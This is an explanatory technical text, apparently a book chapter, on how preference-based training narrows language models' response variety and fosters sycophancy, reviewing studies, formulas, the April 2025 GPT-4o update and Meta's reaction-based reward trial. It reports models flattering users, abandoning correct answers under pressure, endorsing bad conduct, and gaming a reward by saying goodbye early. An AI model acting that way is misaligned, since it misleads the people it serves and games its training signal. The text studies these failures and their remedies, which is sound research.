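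Stock phrases are harder to correct because, as in the counselling experiment, a judge that reads one response at a time can't detect repetition across responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases.

### What counts as variety

Responses can lose variety within a prompt, across prompts or across models, and a model can have one of these problems without the others. Within a prompt, a model may write nearly the same message every time one tenant asks for help. Across prompts, it may write similar messages for tenants with quite different problems, as the counselling model did when it began most replies with "Okay". Across models, several companies' models may all write the same message, so trying another assistant doesn't help.

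### Why optimisation reduces variety

For two responses a and b to the same prompt, the ideal policy satisfies

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] · exp( (r_a − r_b) / β )

so a small difference in reward can become a large difference in probability. Suppose a model writes metaphors that compare time to a river, a thief or a weaver. The effective number of metaphors in the table is the exponential of the entropy. It would be 3 if all three were equally common and 1 if only one ever appeared.

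| | Reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 1.0 | 60% | 62% | 80% | 99.6% |
| Thief | 0.9 | 30% | 28% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Weaver | 0.9 | 10% | 9% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Effective number | | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.03 |

The KL penalty does little to prevent this. A policy that always chooses the river, but otherwise varies its wording as before, diverges from the reference model by only log(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats. At β = 0.02, this lowers the reward by 0.01 points. The penalty strongly discourages text that the reference model rarely writes, but only weakly discourages dropping the less common ideas.

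*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single best response, if there is one. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that the loss of variety with a penalty also comes from the objective's optimal solution, not from a failure of the algorithm. Giving two responses equal rewards doesn't make them equally likely, because if the reference model produces one six times as often as the other, the optimal policy does too.

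A trained model can do worse than the ideal policy when its network can't represent that policy exactly. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when β, the weight on similarity to the reference model, is small, the best policy such a network can reach may concentrate on a few correct answers, because a slightly higher success rate outweighs any loss of similarity.

Raters may add to the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the loss to typicality bias, a tendency of annotators to prefer familiar text. A simple way to model this is to suppose that familiarity adds α · log π_ref(y) to the reward. Among equally good responses, the ideal policy is then proportional to

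π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)

If α equals β, the exponent is 2. The shares of the three metaphors then change from 60%, 30% and 10% to 78%, 20% and 2%, even though the three are equally good.

### How much variety models lose

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT and RLHF versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on summarisation and instruction following. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and measured how much the responses differed in wording and meaning, and how often they contradicted one another. RLHF substantially reduced variety among responses to the same prompt and, on some measures, among responses to different prompts. But the RLHF models did better than the SFT models on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles for a model that had learned to summarise Reddit posts.

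Newer models also lose variety. Cao and colleagues grouped role-play responses by meaning and found that GRPO reduced the average number of groups by 40% to 61% in three small Qwen models. SFT affects variety too. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions and of its complete responses.

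Jiang and colleagues measured how similar responses are within and across models. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat, chose 100 of them, and sampled 50 responses to each from every model. The main results cover 25 models. They measured similarity as the cosine between the embeddings of two responses. Responses to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

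Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found an average within-model similarity of 0.805 in 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. But they argue that responses to unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a style. In the original models' responses, pairs that expressed different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The same-prompt pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but a much smaller one than the original comparison suggests.

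The newer models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% of which compared it to a river. People may also favor this comparison, since it is ancient. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Neither study compares models before and after reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much of the similarity comes from that training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that similarity between different companies' models may come from shared training data or from training on other models' output.

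### Fewer bad responses or fewer good ones

Training is supposed to make bad responses rarer, and that alone can lower measures of variety. Suppose a model has 100 equally likely responses to a prompt and 20 of them are good. A user who samples 16 responses sees about three different good ones. If training removes the 80 bad responses and keeps the rest equally likely, the number of possible responses falls by four fifths, but the user now sees about 11 different good ones. If training instead leaves only two good responses, the user sees at most two.

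A fair test therefore has to count distinct good responses or compare variety at similar quality. The similarity scores above include good and bad responses alike. The counselling and story experiments are more informative. Penalising repeated habits in those experiments raised the outside quality scores, so evidently much of the repetition was not needed for better responses.

How much variety a model needs depends on the task. A tenant with a broken boiler needs one good message and loses nothing if the model always writes the best one, but a novelist looking for ideas needs several different responses. Even perfect scores for individual responses would not measure how useful the whole set is, so a developer who wants variety has to add it to the objective or get it through prompting.

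### Restoring variety with prompts

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased variety on most of the study's measures. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the responses they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase was not statistically significant. They did not test the quality of the metaphors.

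Verbalized sampling prompts a model for several responses at once, such as five jokes about coffee, each with a probability. A program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this with a plain request for many answers, using questions that have many valid ones. With up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.4% of the possibilities with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 89.3%. With GPT-4o, the figures were 92.8% and 77.6%. Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling may therefore come from asking for a list, since each new answer can then depend on the ones before it.

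### Rewarding variety in training

In the formula for the ideal policy, adding β · log(1/π_ref(y)) to the reward cancels the reference model's probability, so equally good responses become equally likely. This bonus would be enormous for gibberish, which the reference model almost never writes, so a developer should give it only to responses that already score well. MARA, a method from GX-Chen and colleagues, rescales rewards to spread probability over all high-scoring regions. They report that it improved variety and performance in language models and in models that generate molecules. *PRISM* (2026) describes other recent methods that reward rare outcomes, differences in meaning or exploration of less-visited options.

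Cao and colleagues give each response a bonus based on how far its meaning is from the average of a small group of responses. If the responses in a group hardly differ, none gets the bonus, which avoids rewarding trivial differences. The table shows the average number of clusters of responses with similar meanings.

| Model | Before this training | PPO | GRPO | With the variety bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
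| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.28 | 1.54 | 1.98 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.08 | 1.97 | 2.39 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.53 | 1.60 | 1.39 | 2.04 |

The bonus restores only part of the lost variety. An experiment with the largest model comes closer to comparing variety at equal quality. Adding the bonus to otherwise identical training raised the number of groups from 1.84 to 2.27, while the score for staying in character hardly changed (4.97 without the bonus, 4.99 with it). Some of the loss of variety was therefore unnecessary for good role-play, but the score for general response quality fell from 2.81 to 2.60 with the bonus.

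When Cao and colleagues kept the bonus but replaced the pairwise comparisons with ordinary scores, the number of groups rose to 7.67 and the score for staying in character fell to 4.22, so part of the added variety came from responses that were out of character.

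## Sycophancy: agreement and flattery

Length and stock phrases mostly affect how a response reads. Sycophancy affects what it tells the user. The term covers several behaviours, and a model can show one without the others:

- **Agreeing with a false claim.** A tenant mentions a right that housing law doesn't give them, and the model writes the message to the landlord as if it did.
- **Giving up a correct answer.** The model explains the law correctly, the tenant replies "Are you sure?", and the model apologises and changes its answer.
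- **Validating conduct.** The tenant admits to shouting at the landlord's receptionist, and the model replies that anyone would have done the same.

### How researchers measure it

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants of the time questions that had known answers, both with and without pressure from the user. Adding a wrong guess to the question, even one the user was "really not sure" about, reduced accuracy by up to 27%. When the user challenged a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised the same poem or argument more when the user claimed to like it.

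Judgments about a person's conduct can't be checked against a set of correct answers, so researchers compare the model's judgments with people's. They might use posts from a Reddit forum where readers judge whether the writer was at fault in a quarrel. They can also retell the quarrel from the other person's side. If the model finds the narrator not at fault in both versions, it is probably siding with whoever asks.

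Agreement alone is a poor measure of sycophancy, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore label each claim with a category such as valid, invalid or contested. They then rate the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and count it as a failure only if the claim called for correction. Their automatic grader matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples.

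### What raters and reward models favour

Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause of sycophancy in the comparisons that train reward models. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a model that predicted the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

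Optimisation can still magnify a preference of that size. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy turns a 56% preference into an elevenfold increase in the odds.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was deliberately severe, because each agreeing response was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples and the crowdworkers couldn't look anything up.

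Newer data suggest that raters do not generally prefer flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how validating the responses were in three sets of human comparisons, then subtracted the share of pairs in which raters preferred the less validating response from the share in which they preferred the more validating one.

| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
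| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The modest gap in HH-RLHF fits the result of Sharma and colleagues, who analysed the same Anthropic data. The preference for agreement is partly reasonable, since valid claims deserve it. The last row shows how much the preference depends on who is judging. Visitors to Chatbot Arena often chose responses that endorsed a bad moral claim, while Community Alignment's annotators, recruited in five countries for a project on diverse values, slightly preferred the opposite. Even reasonable preferences can mislead a reward model, because if most users in the data are right, agreement usually earns the higher score and the model may learn to reward agreement itself.

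AI judges can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values such as empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views". They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against each rubric, and against an opposite rubric that downplayed the value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. The effect is small, especially since the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Training on randomly chosen values sometimes increased agreement and sometimes reduced it.

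### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on a fixed reward makes agreement more common. Take a prompt with a false claim, and let A(y) be 1 if response y agrees with the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal policy weights each response by exp(r/β), so its rate of agreement is a weighted average over the reference model's responses:

E_π*[ A ] = E_ref[ A · exp(r/β) ] / Z

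Here Z is the reference model's average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the reference model's own rate of agreement gives

E_π*[ A ] − E_ref[ A ] = Cov_ref( A, exp(r/β) ) / Z

Agreement therefore rises exactly when it correlates with the exponentiated reward among the starting model's responses. A developer can estimate this before training begins.

The result is easier to use in terms of odds. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over responses that agree, and m₀ the average over those that don't. Then

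odds of agreement after training = odds before · m₁ / m₀

If agreement adds exactly one point to the reward and nothing else differs between the two groups, the ratio is exp(1/β).

| Agreement in the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% |

At β = 1, a model that already agrees 30% of the time ends up agreeing much more often, while one that agrees 1% of the time stays below 3%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge hardly becomes more sycophantic. The last column shows that this protection depends on mild optimisation. In practice, the protection would last longer than the table suggests, because rare behaviours spread slowly during training.

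The average reward for agreement doesn't always determine whether agreement rises or falls. Suppose agreeing responses always score 1, while one correction in ten scores 3 and the rest score 0, so corrections average 0.3. With weak optimisation (β = 2), agreement rises from 30% to 34%. With stronger optimisation (β = 0.5), the high-scoring corrections dominate m₀ and agreement falls to 7%. Agreement can also rise despite having the lower average reward, if a few agreeing responses score extremely well.

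#### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction by adding a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling from an SFT model chose agreeing responses more often on those prompts and less often on the rest. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT model.

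The best-of-N result supports the prediction well because the same procedure moved behaviour in opposite directions depending on the reward. The result also means that a reward model can reduce sycophancy on most prompts while increasing it on a large minority.

#### The proposed penalty

To stop training from increasing agreement, Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward on prompts with a false claim:

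corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ · A(y)

λ = max( 0, β · log( m₁ / m₀ ) )

In the one-point example, λ is 1, which exactly cancels the bonus for agreement. The resulting policy is provably the closest to the ordinary ideal policy, in KL divergence, among all those that agree no more than the reference model does. A model that starts at 30% agreement therefore stays at 30%, so the penalty does not reduce existing sycophancy.

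The penalty also needs a detector that reliably identifies agreement and false claims, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with the penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Gaebler and colleagues' readable reward offers another way to apply such a penalty, because a developer can make its weight on sycophancy negative.

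Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but did not test, that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt rates the responses, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. Chatbot users typically rate responses to their own prompts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

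The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing how the individual scores are weighted can give a flattering response the highest combined score, even if the scores themselves stay the same, as with the forceful draft that cited an invented law.

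The update looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. Thumbs ratings were part of the new reward and also among the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests, so a model that had learned to get good ratings would have looked better in the test.

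By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then promised to include sycophancy in its launch tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results are good.

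It is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report retraining the model without the ratings. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Training on users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled trial at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot add a heart, or "Love" reaction, to about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on this reward, and tested each on at least a million user prompts.

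| | No Love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The approach has advantages because the ratings come from the people the model is meant to serve and nobody has to pay labelers. The reward model also predicted reactions well. Its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on it. People who gave more Love reactions on their first day were also more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later, although this doesn't show that training for those reactions makes people stay.

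The version with the 28% gain lost 16% on helpfulness, and both trained versions lost some safety, although Han and colleagues describe the method as maintaining both. The 28% gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

The most heavily trained version also began saying goodbye before users had finished the conversation, sometimes turn after turn. It learned this because users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat, which made messages with "bye" twice as likely as average to receive one. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

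These results concern tone and reactions, so they don't show that the model agreed with more false claims. However, the reward model could have encouraged such agreement, because it was poor at telling factual responses from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Unwelcome corrections are likely to receive low scores too.

### Which training stage is responsible

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) asked when sycophancy first appears. They tested every published checkpoint of three open models in November 2026, using a separate benchmark for each behaviour in the table. "Challenge" is the rate at which a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, "opinions" is how often it takes the user's side on contested questions, and "advice" combines several measures of uncritical responses to personal problems. All figures are percentages,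 and higher means more sycophantic.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Challenge | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Challenge | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
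| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT model already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. SFT had its clearest effect on advice, where scores rose by 27 to 35 points.

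Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates sycophantic answers from others, then measured how strongly training examples activated it. SFT and preference data scored about equally on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets were always SFT datasets.

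#### Why this doesn't clear reinforcement learning

The 92% figure understates the importance of the later stages on the opinion test. A model with no bias towards the user would score about 50% there, so the excess over 50% is a better measure. OLMo 3's excess was 21.6 points before SFT, 29.6 after it and 43.5 at the end, so SFT added 8.0 points and the later stages added 13.9. Most of the later rise, 11.7 points, came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which followed preference training. Yang and colleagues don't explain why rewarding checkable answers would make a model echo users' political and philosophical opinions. But a study that isolates preference training can find that it contributes little to sycophancy even when reinforcement learning still adds to it.

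The preference training in these pipelines also used DPO or a related method on fixed sets of responses. None of the three models was trained online against a learned reward model, as InstructGPT was, or against users' ratings, as GPT-4o was.

The evidence from the training data is weaker than the benchmark results. SFT and DPO use their examples differently, so the number of examples doesn't show how much each stage changed the model. DPO learns from the difference between two responses, and the chosen response scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected one in all three families. The datasets with the highest scores also contained many cheerful words, such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure tone.

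SFT data can carry the effects of earlier preference training, because much of it comes from larger models that had been through that training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

#### Deference and giving way

A month earlier, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy through 13 checkpoints from five model families and found that two of its forms had different origins.

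They used multiple-choice questions so that they could read the probability a model gave to each option. This let them measure how far a suggestion moves a model separately from how firmly the model held its original answer. Suppose that before the user suggests an option, one model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the user's option 0.2, while another gives them 0.95 and 0.01. The log-odds of the model's answer over the user's option are 1.1 for the first model and 4.6 for the second. A suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 2 toward the user's option changes the first model's answer but not the second's, although it influences both equally.

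By this measure, deference to a claim in the prompt begins in pre-training. A professor's claim influenced every base model more than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". In 196 of 200 checks, whichever of two suggestions influenced a base model more also influenced its finished version more. Later training often made models respond more strongly to a credible source, but it also increased the lead of their own answers by a factor of two to twenty. A finished model can therefore change its answer less often even when the claim influences it at least as much.

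When the user objected to a correct answer without offering a reason or another answer, base models mostly kept it. Every later checkpoint, including those trained only with SFT, abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. Finished models abandoned more than half of their correct answers on the questions where their confidence was lowest. When the user named a different option, post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions, and several did so almost regardless of their initial confidence.

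#### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies seem to disagree about how base models respond to challenges, but they used quite different challenges. Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned 59% to 78% of correct answers when rebuttals escalated from simple disagreement to claims of authority, arguments and citations. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept their answers when the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative. When the user did name an alternative, the base version of Llama 3.1 switched about half the time. That same model, which is the starting point for Tülu 3, abandoned 59% of correct answers in Yang and colleagues' test.

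The two studies agree on the later training stages that both examined. Both found that Tülu 3 was less likely to give way after DPO than after SFT, and that OLMo models became more likely to give way during training after SFT, although the studies tested different OLMo generations. Their main results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Yao and colleagues read only a single answer letter, so neither study shows what happens in large models that reason before answering.

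They don't contradict Shapira and colleagues either. The covariance formula takes the starting model's rate of agreement as given and predicts that training can move it either way, depending on the reward. Pre-training and SFT largely set that starting rate, and the reward then multiplies the odds of agreement. Removing sycophantic examples from the SFT data leaves a biased reward less to amplify, but a sufficiently biased reward can still make the model sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues saw signs of both influences in 2023. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and during that training some forms of sycophancy increased while the reward failed to remove the others.

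### Remedies

#### Instructions and context

The easiest way to reduce sycophancy is to instruct the model against it. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested eight versions of Google's Gemini on 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy, with responses scored from 1 (no sycophancy) to 5. A short system prompt telling the model to put truth before agreement lowered the average score from 2.21 to 1.16. A longer one that made the model check the facts and decide on a stance before answering lowered it only to 1.42. On prompts that demanded praise, the short version lowered the score from 3.27 to 1.28.

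These figures probably overstate how well the method works. A Gemini model did the scoring, and the raters for the human check were Keough and four people from Keough's circle. Every prompt was meant to elicit sycophancy, so the test couldn't show whether the instruction made models contradict users who were right.

Developers can also control what information about the user the model receives. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. An assistant with memory could therefore omit the profile when a question calls for a factual correction, although this would also remove details that might improve the answer.

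#### Training

Another option is to change the reward model's instructions. Sharma and colleagues made a reward model less sycophantic by starting each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Best-of-N sampling with this version consistently produced less sycophantic responses than with the original. The original left much room for improvement. On the hardest misconceptions, when each response was chosen from 4,096 candidates, about 75% of the chosen responses were sycophantic with the original, compared with about 25% with an ideal reward model that always preferred the truth.

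*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses personal advice, where the truth is harder to establish, by training the model to consider the other people involved. A frozen copy of the model lists the people affected by the user's situation and keeps the three most relevant. The model being trained writes ten responses, some from those people's points of view. The frozen copy then judges whether each person, including the user, would accept or veto each response. Responses that everyone accepts become the preferred examples in a variant of DPO. In the landlord example, the receptionist would presumably veto a reply that defended the shouting.

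| Behaviour | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a stated intention to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Clears a user whom Reddit readers found at fault | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Clears both sides of the same quarrel | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Differs from people in how often it endorses users asking for advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points | 0 points |

The first and last rows count only responses that clearly endorse or criticise the user's action. On statements of harmful intent, Qwen3-8B took such a stance in 16% of its responses before training and 86% afterwards, so the rates before and after training cover very different shares of its responses. Taking a stance more often is itself an improvement here. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained a model to stay neutral, but when a user admitted to cheating on a partner, it still comforted the user and did not address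 the cheating.

The researchers trained a separate model for each dataset, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of conversation. The targets also come from crowds, and the judgement of Reddit readers is not a universal standard of conduct. The trained model wrongly found fault with users whom the readers had cleared more often than the alternatives did, although this bias did not appear when both sides told their story. A test that included only users who were wrong would not have detected this error.
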